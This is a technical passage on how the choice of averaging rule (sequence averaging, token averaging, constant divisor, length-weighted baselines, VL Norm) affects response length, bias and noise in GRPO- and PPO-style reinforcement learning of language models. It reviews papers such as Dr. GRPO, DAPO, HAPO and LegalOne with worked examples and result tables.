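An appendix to the same paper contains evidence against length bias as the main reason R1-Zero's responses grew longer. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The average string length of correct responses was 621 for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while incorrect responses averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Both kinds grew about eightfold, although the bias should have limited the growth of correct responses. The comparison is not clean, because R1-Zero solved harder questions than the base model did, and harder questions need longer answers. Still, a pressure towards brief correct answers cannot have been the main influence on length.

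In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) doubt that the bias matters much in GRPO. They remark that correct and incorrect responses contribute about equally to each update, so their opposite effects on length mostly balance. In the formula above, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for both kinds of response, so the effects cancel at any success rate if $m_+$ equals $m_-$. But even with equal total weight, part of the bias remains if the two kinds differ in length or the model can lengthen one kind separately.

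Their experiments give better reasons for doubt. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images and text, with GRPO and with a related method called GSPO. GSPO computes one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clips whole responses instead of tokens. Both methods divide by response length, but with everything else the same, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO.

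Liu, Yin and colleagues blame GSPO's clipping, which in their set-up removes more incorrect responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones. When the researchers cancelled the division by multiplying each response's loss by its length, the average response on the validation set grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Removing the division had shortened responses in the Dr. GRPO experiments, so its effect on length depends on the rest of the algorithm.

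Response length also depends on the training questions. Under GSPO, the vision model's responses became much shorter when it trained on a general set of image questions, but grew longer when the researchers added the *DAPO* mathematics problems, which need longer reasoning. The reward explains the difference, because training lengthens responses when longer ones are more often correct, whatever the averaging rule.

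Samineni and colleagues tracked the lengths of correct and incorrect responses separately on the Countdown number puzzle, again reporting them only as curves. While they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, incorrect responses to test questions first shortened and then became much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. Training with fixed weights on correct and incorrect responses gave a similar pattern, but training on correct responses alone left both lengths roughly steady. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in incorrect responses to sharing the advantage uniformly and scaling it by length.

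The length bias predicts long failures, but these curves have other possible explanations. The number of incorrect answers fell during training, so those that remained probably came from harder puzzles, where responses would be longer anyway. The experiments ran in verl, and the paper does not list the averaging rule among its settings. If the runs used token averaging, verl's current default, they never divided by each response's own length. Uniform sharing alone cannot be the cause either, because a shared advantage with a constant divisor gives a length-changing token a value of zero.

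Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, offer indirect evidence that learning from failures leaves responses longer than learning from successes does. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on incorrect responses only, and another on correct responses only. Cutting answers off at 8,192 tokens at test time lowered the first model's AIME 2024 score by 3.9 points and the second's by 1.3. The same limit lowered the untrained model's score by 16 points, so both kinds of training, which also used that limit, probably shortened responses.

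### A rival account from PPO

Fatemi and colleagues agree that incorrect answers make responses longer, but they reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. They point out that a longer response has more token losses in the numerator as well as a larger denominator. They prove instead that when a response has a negative advantage, making its end token less likely reduces the loss. Negative advantages would then lengthen responses whatever the divisor.

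A simple example helps to test both points. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of ending its response after each token, and a single parameter, the logit of ending, sets that chance everywhere. Take an incorrect response of 100 tokens with an advantage of −1. Training penalises ending at the last token, which pushes the logit down by 0.99. It also penalises continuing at each of the 99 earlier tokens, which pushes the logit up by 0.01 each time. The total is exactly zero. Fatemi and colleagues' theorem covers only the last token.

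Responses of other lengths do not balance individually. Without division by length, an incorrect response of 50 tokens lowers the logit for ending the response by 0.5, and one of 400 tokens raises it by 3. The average over all the lengths this model produces is zero. Sequence averaging changes these pushes to −0.01 and +0.0075, so a 400-token failure now encourages ending less than a 50-token failure discourages it. The average becomes −0.037, which means that incorrect responses, on average, push the model toward longer responses. This bias remains even though the calculation accounts for the numerator growing with length. Correct responses with an advantage of +1 contribute the opposite, +0.037, if their lengths follow the same distribution.

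The rival account is stronger for PPO. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Responses still grew longer, and the policy loss fell as they did. Because the reward was the same for every response, it cannot explain this growth, and the cause must be something in the algorithm.

They trace it to PPO's setting $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, they show, the average loss of a response is roughly proportional to

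$$-\frac{R-V}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $V$ is the critic's estimate just before the last token and $T$ is the length. If the reward falls short of the estimate, the loss is positive and shrinks as the response gets longer.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, the $T$ in the formula comes from averaging the loss over the response, the same division that the audit found in PPO code. Before that division, the advantages of a long response add up to about 20 times the critic's error at $\lambda=0.95$, whatever its length. Second, a lower loss for long responses does not by itself make them more likely, because the gradient treats the lengths of sampled responses as fixed. Under the formula, the loss falls whenever responses lengthen, for any reason, as it did in the experiment.

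But a $\lambda$ below 1 can lengthen responses in another way, even without that division. Suppose the critic gives the same estimate at every token, and it is too high by 1. In the model above, the last token of a 100-token failure still pushes the logit of ending down by 0.99. The earlier tokens get advantages that shrink by 5 percent with each step back from the end, so together they push the logit up by only 0.19 instead of 0.99. The net push is −0.80, which makes ending less likely. At $\lambda=1$ it would be zero. The effect disappears once the critic correctly predicts −0.5 everywhere, because all the advantages are then zero.

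None of this can happen in GRPO on problems that the model never solves, because every advantage in such a group is zero. Groups with all-zero advantages are common. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in DeepScaleR-40K, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems, only 46.9 percent of the problems got a mix of correct and incorrect answers.

Fatemi and colleagues also trained the same DeepSeek model with GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems, and its responses quickly fell below 80 tokens. With no reward signal, only the penalty for drifting from the original model remained, and they suggest that shorter responses incur less of it. On AIME problems that the model solved between 16 and 38 percent of the time, responses shortened as accuracy rose under both PPO and GRPO. This fits the finding that a general tendency toward longer responses is outweighed when incorrect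 responses are already longer than correct ones. Before the extra training, this model's incorrect responses on MATH500 averaged 11,519 tokens and its correct ones 3,518. The shortening also fits a simpler explanation, that rambling leads to mistakes and the reward discourages it.

### Evidence from 2026

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) ran the closest thing to an independent test of the length division in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They compared sequence averaging with token averaging, dividing by the standard deviation in both cases, so only the averaging rule differed. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, sequence averaging left incorrect responses much longer than correct ones, as Liu and colleagues would predict, and training was unstable. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that already wrote long solutions, training was stable. They reported the length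 gap only as a curve and did not test the constant divisor.

Nohara and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much lengths vary among responses to the same question. At the start of training, the standard deviation of those lengths was 110 percent of their mean for the Qwen model and 45 percent for the DeepSeek model. Greater variation in length makes the 1/length weights more unequal. The bias may therefore matter most for base models, whose answers to one question range from a line to several pages.

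Nohara and colleagues also tried a method that samples 16 responses per question and trains only on the 8 shortest. Its inventors had reported shorter outputs, but in this replication outputs grew throughout training on both models, and late in training they were longer than with plain token averaging. Nohara and colleagues suspect that the filter removes long failures from training, so the model isn't penalized for them. Sequence averaging has a milder form of this effect because it gives long failures less weight per token.

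Other training choices can reverse the trend in length. When Nohara and colleagues sampled responses to 512 questions at a time and updated the model on 32 of them at each step, the Qwen model's responses became shorter and its scores fell. When they sampled 64 questions and made a single update, responses grew steadily longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with standard GRPO to answer questions about sound ended up writing almost nothing, because short answers were enough to earn the reward.

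## Token averaging in DAPO and the imbalance it creates

*DAPO* also dropped sequence averaging in March 2025, the same month Liu and colleagues published Dr. GRPO. The team was training Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, to write solutions thousands of tokens long, and it argued for token averaging based on what happened to the longest solutions.

### Two reasons for token averaging

DAPO argues that the model learns too little from long correct responses under sequence averaging. Suppose two correct responses in a group have 500 and 10,000 tokens, and in both the model checks its work and catches an error. Under sequence averaging, the checking step in the long response has one-twentieth of the weight of the same step in the short one. The model would then be slow to learn habits that appear mainly in long solutions. Under token averaging, the step has the same weight in both responses.

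The team also noticed that extremely long responses often contained gibberish or repeated words. Sequence averaging gives a failed response of 10,000 tokens the same total penalty as one of 500, so each gibberish token in the longer response receives very little of that penalty.

This second argument works better for gibberish than for repetition. Once a model is stuck in a loop, it might give the next repeated word a probability of 0.999. With an advantage of −1, the push on that word's logit is −0.001, or −0.02 with twenty times the weight. A nonsense word with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of −0.95 before any weighting. Token averaging can therefore discourage repetition mainly where the loop begins, while the model is still uncertain what to write.

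### What the DAPO experiments isolate

DAPO reports that sequence averaging led to an "unhealthy increase" in entropy and response length, and supports this with two training curves. But a rise in entropy is not bad in itself. The same paper widens PPO's upper clip range to stop entropy from collapsing, and finds that a slow rise helps performance. It associates only very high entropy with gibberish and repetition.

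For accuracy, *DAPO* reports a cumulative ablation, in which each version keeps all the changes above it:

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + wider upper clip range | 38 |
| + soft overlong penalty | 41 |
| + token averaging | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

(Dynamic sampling replaces prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, so that every group in the batch has a reward signal.)

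Token averaging raised the score by one point, from 41 to 42. The team acknowledges that the gain was small and says that the main benefits were more stable training and healthier growth in response length. Each score averages 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, so one point is about 10 more correct answers out of 960. Chance in those attempts alone could give each score a standard error of up to 1.6 points, before counting variation between training runs. The gain is therefore weak evidence that token averaging affects accuracy.

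A cumulative ablation also can't show what each change would do by itself. Token averaging might have added more to the original GRPO, or nothing, and the eight points from dynamic sampling might have depended on token averaging. The order matters because two of the earlier changes already deal with long responses. For example, no averaging rule can penalize gibberish in responses that overlong filtering removes.

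The soft overlong penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and increases linearly to −1 at 20,480. At 18,432 tokens it is −0.5, so a correct response of that length gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, and an incorrect one gets −1.5 instead of −1. The penalty gives the model a reason to avoid very long responses under any averaging rule, and it was in place before the team added token averaging.

### Why the longer side outweighs the other

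Huang and colleagues derive the cost of token averaging from the size of GRPO's advantages, which are $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for a correct response and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for an incorrect one when $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct. Let $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ be the mean lengths of the correct and incorrect responses. The correct side has $k\bar T_+$ tokens, so its tokens' advantages add up to

$$k\,\bar T_+\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}=\sqrt{k(G-k)}\;\bar T_+$$

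The same step for the incorrect side gives $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar T_-$. Token averaging divides both by the total number of tokens, $N$, so the objective is

$$\mathcal J_{\text{token}}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

where $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the averages, over the tokens of each side, of PPO's clipped quantity with the advantage factored out. Everything outside the brackets is common to both sides, so the two sides have weights in proportion to their mean lengths. This is sign-length coupling. Under sequence averaging, $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ drop out and the sides have equal weight.

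The balance between correct and incorrect responses depends on the mean length of each side, not its total number of tokens. If one response of 600 tokens is correct and 15 responses of 200 tokens each are incorrect, the incorrect side has five times as many tokens, but the correct side has three times the total weight. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation does not fix this imbalance, because the division rescales both sides equally.

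The group used earlier has correct responses of 100 and 300 tokens and incorrect ones of 200 and 1,000, so the mean lengths are 200 and 600. The average advantage over all 1,600 tokens is −0.5, so this group lowers the probability of filler more than it raises it. With a constant divisor, these effects still average to zero over many groups, so the imbalance adds only noise.

Huang and colleagues present training curves as confirmation of the coupling. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy loss stayed far above zero under token averaging and close to zero under sequence averaging. But this difference follows from how the loss is calculated. While all the ratios equal 1, the loss under token averaging is the average token advantage with its sign reversed, which is +0.5 in the example. Under sequence averaging, it is zero because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The curves confirm that incorrect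 responses were longer, but they don't show that the imbalance did any harm.

### Tests of separate averaging

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence with training runs that compare token averaging and sequence averaging with their own rule, separate averaging. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems) and Polaris (about 53,000). Each run lasted 500 steps, with 128 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. Apart from the averaging rule, every run used the same algorithm, which followed *DAPO*.

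They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, with eight responses to each problem. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, first at its peak during training and then at the last step:

| Training set and model | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Separate averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
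| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Separate averaging had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings. It led the next-best rule by 0.3 points in two of them and by 2.1 points in the third, Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k. Huang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, they varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so only the 2.1-point lead looks larger than chance variation.

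They also score the models by the best of their eight responses. Across both measures, at the peak and at the end of training, separate averaging came first in 10 of 16 comparisons. Token averaging won three of the four comparisons for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Polaris. For Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris, separate averaging came last on the best-of-eight measure, with 55.5 percent compared with 57.3 percent for sequence averaging.

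The rules differ more clearly in stability. From peak to last step, accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 points under token averaging, 2.6 under sequence averaging and 2.0 under separate averaging. The fall was largest under token averaging in all four settings. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the fall under all three rules, because the peak is the highest of many noisy evaluations.

Huang and colleagues also propose a way to predict which of the older rules will do better. Token averaging should do better when response lengths vary a lot but correct and incorrect responses have similar mean lengths, because sequence averaging then gives long responses too little weight and the coupling is mild. Sequence averaging should do better when lengths vary little but the mean lengths of correct and incorrect responses differ. In their training measurements, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the larger variation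 in length and generally the smaller gap between means, and they report that token averaging suited it better. They found the reverse for Qwen3-1.7B.

The accuracies fit this prediction only loosely. With both models, sequence averaging ended with higher accuracy than token averaging on DAPO-17k, but token averaging reached a higher peak on Polaris. The models also differ in size and earlier training, so we cannot conclude from two models that length statistics are the cause. Nohara and colleagues provide some outside support, having found sequence averaging unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose response lengths varied widely.

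Separate averaging still makes a token's weight depend on length. If a group has only one incorrect response, the mean length of the incorrect responses is that response's length, so its tokens have the same weight as under sequence averaging. The longer that response is, the smaller the penalty on each token.

### A baseline weighted by length

A different baseline can also balance the two sides, with no change to token averaging. The sides balance when the advantages of all the tokens in the group add up to zero:

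$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}L_i(R_i-b)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b=\frac{\sum_i L_iR_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ and $R_i$ is its reward. This baseline is the mean reward per token, rather than the usual mean reward per response. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is the fraction of the group's tokens that are in correct responses.

In the example group, 400 of the 1,600 tokens belong to correct responses, so $b$ is 0.25. Each token in a correct response has an advantage of 0.75, and each token in an incorrect one has an advantage of −0.25. The advantages sum to 400 × 0.75 = 300 over the correct responses and 1,200 × (−0.25) = −300 over the incorrect ones. With the usual baseline of 0.5, the sums would be 200 and −600.

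The two advantages have the same 3-to-1 ratio as the token weights under separate averaging. These ratios match in any group with rewards of 0 and 1, because both methods make the size of a token's push inversely proportional to the number of tokens in the group that share its reward. Until the probability ratios move away from 1, the two methods push the model in the same direction and differ only in how much weight they give each group.

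Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, arrived at the same formula by trying to reduce noise. The noise in a response's update grows with the squared length of its total score gradient, so a baseline should fit best the rewards of the responses with the largest gradients. If $\psi$ is the sum of a response's score gradients, the baseline that minimises the variance is

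$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\lVert\psi\rVert^2R\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\lVert\psi\rVert^2\big]}$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the baseline becomes a length-weighted mean if the gradients of different tokens are roughly at right angles and similar in size, because $\lVert\psi\rVert^2$ is then proportional to the number of tokens. Hao and colleagues use this baseline without PPO's ratio or clipping, train only on fresh responses, and don't divide by response length.

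Token gradients vary widely in size, however, and are close to zero for tokens the model is nearly certain of. Suppose the 1,000-token response in the example spends 800 tokens repeating one phrase, and those tokens contribute nothing to the gradient. Its effective length is then 200, and the best baseline is 400/800, or 0.5, the same as the ordinary group mean. Length weighting therefore overcorrects when the long failures are mostly repetition.

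Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, used this baseline to train models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for Chinese law. They added it to DAPO's algorithm in a curriculum that began with reciting statutes, in at most 1,024 tokens, and ended with drafting legal documents. They measure noise by $\sum_iL_i(R_i-b)^2$ and show that replacing the group mean $\bar R$ with the length-weighted baseline $b$ lowers it by

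$$\Big(\sum_i L_i\Big)(\bar R-b)^2$$

In the example, the sum falls from 400 to 300. The result holds for any lengths and rewards, but it relies on the same assumption about gradients.

On LexEval, a legal benchmark, the reinforcement learning stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 68.3 to 71.2. Li and colleagues compare that stage only with no reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the baseline.

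The software company Cognition also used a length-weighted baseline for its model SWE-2 and described the method in its launch post of 10 September 2026. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) cites the post for an example of a baseline chosen to reduce variance.

*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (HAPO; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest experimental evidence. HAPO gives each token its response's reward, subtracts the mean over all tokens in the group, which is the length-weighted baseline, and divides by the standard deviation over the same tokens. In the example, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, or 0.43, so the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. They still sum to zero over all the tokens.

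HAPO's three other parts adjust the sampling temperature, the advantages and the clip range according to each token's entropy. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. Token-level normalisation alone raised the average from DAPO's 46.97 percent to 48.56, a gain of 1.6 points. Adding it to a version that already had the changes to advantages and clipping raised the average from 48.74 to 49.42, a gain of 0.7 points. The gain measured for one part in a cumulative ablation can therefore depend heavily on the order in which the parts are added.

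### Does the length-weighted baseline keep the gradient unbiased?

Li and colleagues offer a proof that their baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The standard argument requires a baseline that does not depend on the token in question, and they say theirs meets this condition because it is a fixed statistic of the batch. But the baseline includes the response's own reward and length, and both can depend on its tokens.

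The ordinary group mean includes the response's own reward too, but that only scales the average update by a constant. Schwab proves the same for batches with one response per prompt, and adds that a baseline in the form of a ratio, estimated from the same batch, creates a further dependence. His case is a baseline weighted by 1/length, but the problem is the same here, as a little algebra shows. Let $M_i$ be the number of tokens in all the other responses, and let $b_{-i}$ be the length-weighted baseline computed from those responses alone. Then

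$$R_i-b=\frac{M_i}{M_i+L_i}\,\big(R_i-b_{-i}\big)$$

In the example, the other responses in the 1,000-token failure's group total 600 tokens, 400 of them in correct responses. The failure's advantage against the others is therefore −400/600, or −0.667, and multiplying by 600/1,600 gives −0.25, as before.

The baseline $b_{-i}$ causes no bias because it does not depend on response $i$. But the fraction in front of it shrinks as the response gets longer, so a longer incorrect response still gets a smaller penalty per token. This is a weaker form of the bias in sequence averaging.

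In the earlier example, a token's only effect is to stretch failures from 100 to 400 tokens. Under sequence averaging, that token was worth as much as a gain of 19 percentage points in the chance of success. With the length-weighted baseline and a constant divisor, the equivalent gain is smaller. If the token is rare, it is about 11 points in a group of 4, 4 points in a group of 16 and 1 point in a group of 64.

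Using $b_{-i}$ itself as the baseline, with a constant divisor, would remove the bias completely, but the two sides would no longer balance. In the example, their totals would be 357 and 724 instead of 300 each.

Li and colleagues justify the new baseline by arguing that the ordinary one has a length bias, penalising long failures too heavily and rewarding long successes too generously. This can happen in a single group, but the ordinary baseline with a constant divisor has no such bias when averaged over many groups. The length-weighted baseline introduces a small bias in exchange for less noise.

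### Does token averaging lengthen or shorten responses?

Papers disagree about how token averaging affects response length. *DAPO* reports that sequence averaging let responses grow too long and that token averaging made the growth healthier. It also notes that token averaging gives long responses more influence on the update. Liu, Liu and colleagues observed that long incorrect responses dominated DAPO's updates, and they link this to falling entropy and shorter responses. In their comparison, HAPO kept responses longer than DAPO did. *LegalOne* objects that token averaging penalizes long failures too much and gives long successes too much credit. The first effect would shorten responses, and the second would lengthen them.

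The earlier model with a 1 percent chance of stopping after each token shows how all these effects can arise. Without division by length, a response of $T$ tokens with advantage $A$ pushes the logit of stopping by $A(1-0.01T)$. The table gives the total push under each rule, using undivided advantages, for the example group and for the same group with the correct and incorrect lengths swapped. The sequence averaging row is scaled by the group's mean length of 400 to make it comparable. Positive numbers favour stopping sooner.

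| Rule | Incorrect responses longer | Correct responses longer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Token averaging | +4 | −4 |
| Token averaging, length-weighted baseline | +1 | −1 |

Token averaging reacts most strongly to whichever responses are longer, the failures or the successes. When failures are longer, it shortens responses more than sequence averaging does, as in *DAPO*, and more than a length-weighted baseline does, as in HAPO's comparison. When successes are longer, it lengthens responses more than either does. If length were unrelated to success, these single-group effects would average out to zero over many groups under a constant divisor, and nearly to zero under token averaging over a large batch.

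Other parts of the training also affect length. The DAPO and HAPO runs both penalized overlong responses directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues saw entropy collapse and responses shorten when they trained with both the imbalance and a looser lower clip range for uncertain tokens, which let the probabilities of those tokens fall quickly.

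## Bias, noise and the choice of an averaging rule

The length-weighted baseline adds a little bias to reduce noise, and choosing an averaging rule involves the same tradeoff. A constant divisor has no length bias on average, but each training step uses a single batch, whose update differs randomly from the average. In any one step, the update from a rule with a small bias and little noise can be closer to the right direction than the update from an unbiased but noisy one.

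### Noise grows with length

Before any division, a response contributes its advantage times the sum of its tokens' score gradients. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, assume that these gradients vary independently and by similar amounts, which makes the variance of the sum proportional to the number of tokens. To check this, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer one mathematics question 128 times and measured how far each response's gradient lay from the mean of all 128, using three weight matrices in the model's last layer. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to length. (The pattern should break down for a response stuck in a loop, because text the model is nearly certain of adds length but almost no gradient.)

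They then look for the weights that give the least noise. If response $i$ has length $L_i$ and weight $x_i$, and $V$ is the variance per token, the problem is to minimise

$$V\sum_{i=1}^{G}L_i\,x_i^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{G}x_i=\frac1M$$

where $M$ is a constant that fixes the overall size of the update. Moving a little weight from one response to another changes the variance in proportion to the difference between their values of $L_ix_i$. At the minimum no such move helps, so $L_ix_i$ must be the same for every response:

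$$x_i=\frac1M\cdot\frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}$$

He and colleagues also allow a milder version, which replaces $1/L_i$ with $1/L_i^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ all responses have equal weight, as with a constant divisor. For two responses of 100 and 400 tokens, with $M$ set to 1, the weights are:

| | Weight, 100 tokens | Weight, 400 tokens | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
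| $\alpha=0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 125$V$ |
| $\alpha=0.75$ | 0.74 | 0.26 | 82$V$ |
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80$V$ |

With equal weights, a developer would need 56 percent more responses to reach the minimum noise. Setting $\alpha=0.75$ avoids most of those extra responses and leaves the long response with more influence.

Whether the lower variance justifies the bias depends on the batch size. If the squared bias of the $\alpha=1$ weights is $0.1V$, then with $n$ such pairs of responses their expected squared error is $0.1V+80V/n$, compared with $125V/n$ for the equal weights. The $\alpha=1$ weights therefore have the smaller expected error only for batches of fewer than 450 pairs. Over successive steps, noise partly cancels but bias accumulates in the same direction, so the acceptable bias in a long training run is smaller than this one-step comparison suggests.

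λ-GRPO, the method of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, makes the preference for short or long responses a parameter that training adjusts. Such a parameter needs care if the ordinary training loss sets it. In a group whose correct responses are shorter, shifting weight towards short responses lowers the loss at once, although the model has not improved.

### Does the minimum-variance rule remove the bias?

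He and colleagues describe their weights as unbiased for every $\alpha$. They prove this by treating each response's gradient as an estimate of the same true gradient and each length as a fixed number. Since the weights add up to $1/M$, the expected value of the weighted sum is then the true gradient divided by $M$. But the lengths depend on what the model generates, and responses of different lengths do not have the same average gradient.

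The problem arises with the earlier token, whose only effect is to lengthen failed responses from 100 to 400 tokens. Suppose the model picks this token half the time and succeeds half the time. The 400-token responses are then all failures that contain the token, and each lowers the token's logit by 0.25. The 100-token responses raise the logit by 0.083 on average and are three times as common, so the two groups cancel if every response has equal weight. If each short response has four times the weight of a long one, the token becomes more likely.

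At $\alpha=1$ the rule is in fact sequence averaging with a different scale for each group. Dividing He and colleagues' weight by the original GRPO's weight, $1/(GL_i)$, gives

$$\frac{G}{M\sum_j 1/L_j}$$

This is the group's harmonic mean length divided by $M$, which is the same for every response in the group. Within a group, short responses therefore keep exactly the advantage over long ones that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove, and only the balance between prompts changes. The earlier group, with lengths of 100, 300, 200 and 1,000, has a harmonic mean of 207, so its weight relative to sequence averaging is about twice that of a group of four 100-token responses.

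He et al. identify a different fault in sequence averaging. Its updates shrink as responses grow during training. Their rule holds the total weight constant, but the AdamW optimizer already offsets much of the shrinkage.

### What the VL Norm experiments found

The experiments vary only the averaging rule, and every run divides the advantages by the standard deviation. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the Countdown number puzzle and on mathematics problems. Each batch had 128 prompts, with 10 responses per prompt and a limit of 3,072 tokens. The table gives percent accuracy at each run's best checkpoint, averaged over eight responses per problem.

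| Rule | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| Token averaging | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 | 67.2 |
| Constant divisor | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 | 66.2 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha=0.75$ | 83.8 | 79.7 | 51.7 | 59.2 | 68.6 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha=1$ | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 | 69.1 |

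On Countdown, sequence averaging beat the constant divisor by 3.0 and 3.7 points, even though only the constant divisor is free of length bias. The lead grew to 5.5 points when He and colleagues raised the length limit to 8,192 tokens for the smaller model. Responses on this task often ran past the limit, and He and colleagues think these very long responses dominated the gradient. They also saw sudden jumps in entropy under token averaging and the constant divisor, often with drops in accuracy. On mathematics, the three older rules differed by less than one point, which is too little to rank them without repeated runs.

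The results for VL Norm itself are harder to interpret. On the smaller Countdown model, it beat sequence averaging by 3.6 points. At $\alpha=1$ the two rules use the same weights within a group, so the lead must come from the balance between prompts, the size of the updates or chance. On the larger Countdown model, sequence averaging was slightly ahead.

He and colleagues also replaced token averaging in *DAPO* with their rule. On Countdown with the 3-billion-parameter model, this version needed 375 steps to reach the 86.6 percent that *DAPO* reached after 1,000, and it finished 4.6 points higher. Neither of *DAPO*'s remedies for overlong responses helped in this setting. Filtering overlong responses out of the loss led to the longest responses, probably because nothing then discouraged them, and the soft penalty led to the shortest.

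### No weighting gives both

Sequence averaging gives every response the same total weight, and a constant divisor removes length bias. A weighting based on length cannot do both. Suppose each token in a response of $T$ tokens has weight $w(T)$. For the token that only stretches failures, from $T_1$ to $T_2$ tokens, the average weighted advantage is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[w(T_1)-w(T_2)\big]$$

where $p$ is the chance of success. The token does nothing for the reward, so an unbiased rule must make this zero, which requires $w(T_1)=w(T_2)$. The two lengths could be anything, so $w$ has to be constant. Equal influence requires $T\,w(T)$ to be the same for every response, which means that $w$ must fall as $1/T$. Both conditions can hold only if all responses have the same length.

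One could also measure influence by the typical size of a response's gradient. If token gradients are roughly uncorrelated, that size grows with the square root of the length $T$, and equal influence requires weights of $1/\sqrt T$. These weights also vary with length, so the conflict remains.

A research group at Alibaba and Tsinghua University has studied this problem in two papers. In *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued in April that correcting the loss does not fix a deeper problem, which is that responses of unequal length are not comparable to begin with. They propose training on pairs of equal length, where a constant weight and a weight of $1/T$ coincide. However, if the software keeps only responses that happen to match another in length, which responses are used for training still depends on their length.

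In July Ding and colleagues published the general result as *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. Schwab notes that their analysis makes explicit assumptions about which policies the model can represent. Such assumptions are necessary because the proof sketched above works only if the model can lengthen its failed responses without changing anything else. Otherwise, the two aims might be compatible.

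The main reasons to give each response equal influence are that it limits noise and stops whichever side is longer from dominating a batch. But a response of 10,000 tokens contains far more choices than one of 100, and there is no obvious reason why the two sets of choices should have the same total influence. The plain policy gradient gives each choice its own term, so a longer response has more total weight.

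*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists every object in a crowded image, a task where the choice of averaging rule matters. A good response that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops too soon may be a tenth as long. Sequence averaging gives each token in the short response about ten times the weight. If the short response has a negative advantage, the extra weight usefully discourages stopping too soon. Early in training, however, shorter responses were more likely to have positive advantages, so the extra weight pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects.

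*Cliff* (2026) defends letting long responses keep their influence. It calculates that when all tokens share an advantage, a group's net push towards longer responses is positive only if its correct responses are longer than its incorrect ones. A model therefore gains nothing by padding its answers unless longer answers are correct more often. This is a reasonable defence against padding, although the correct responses in a single group may be longer by chance.

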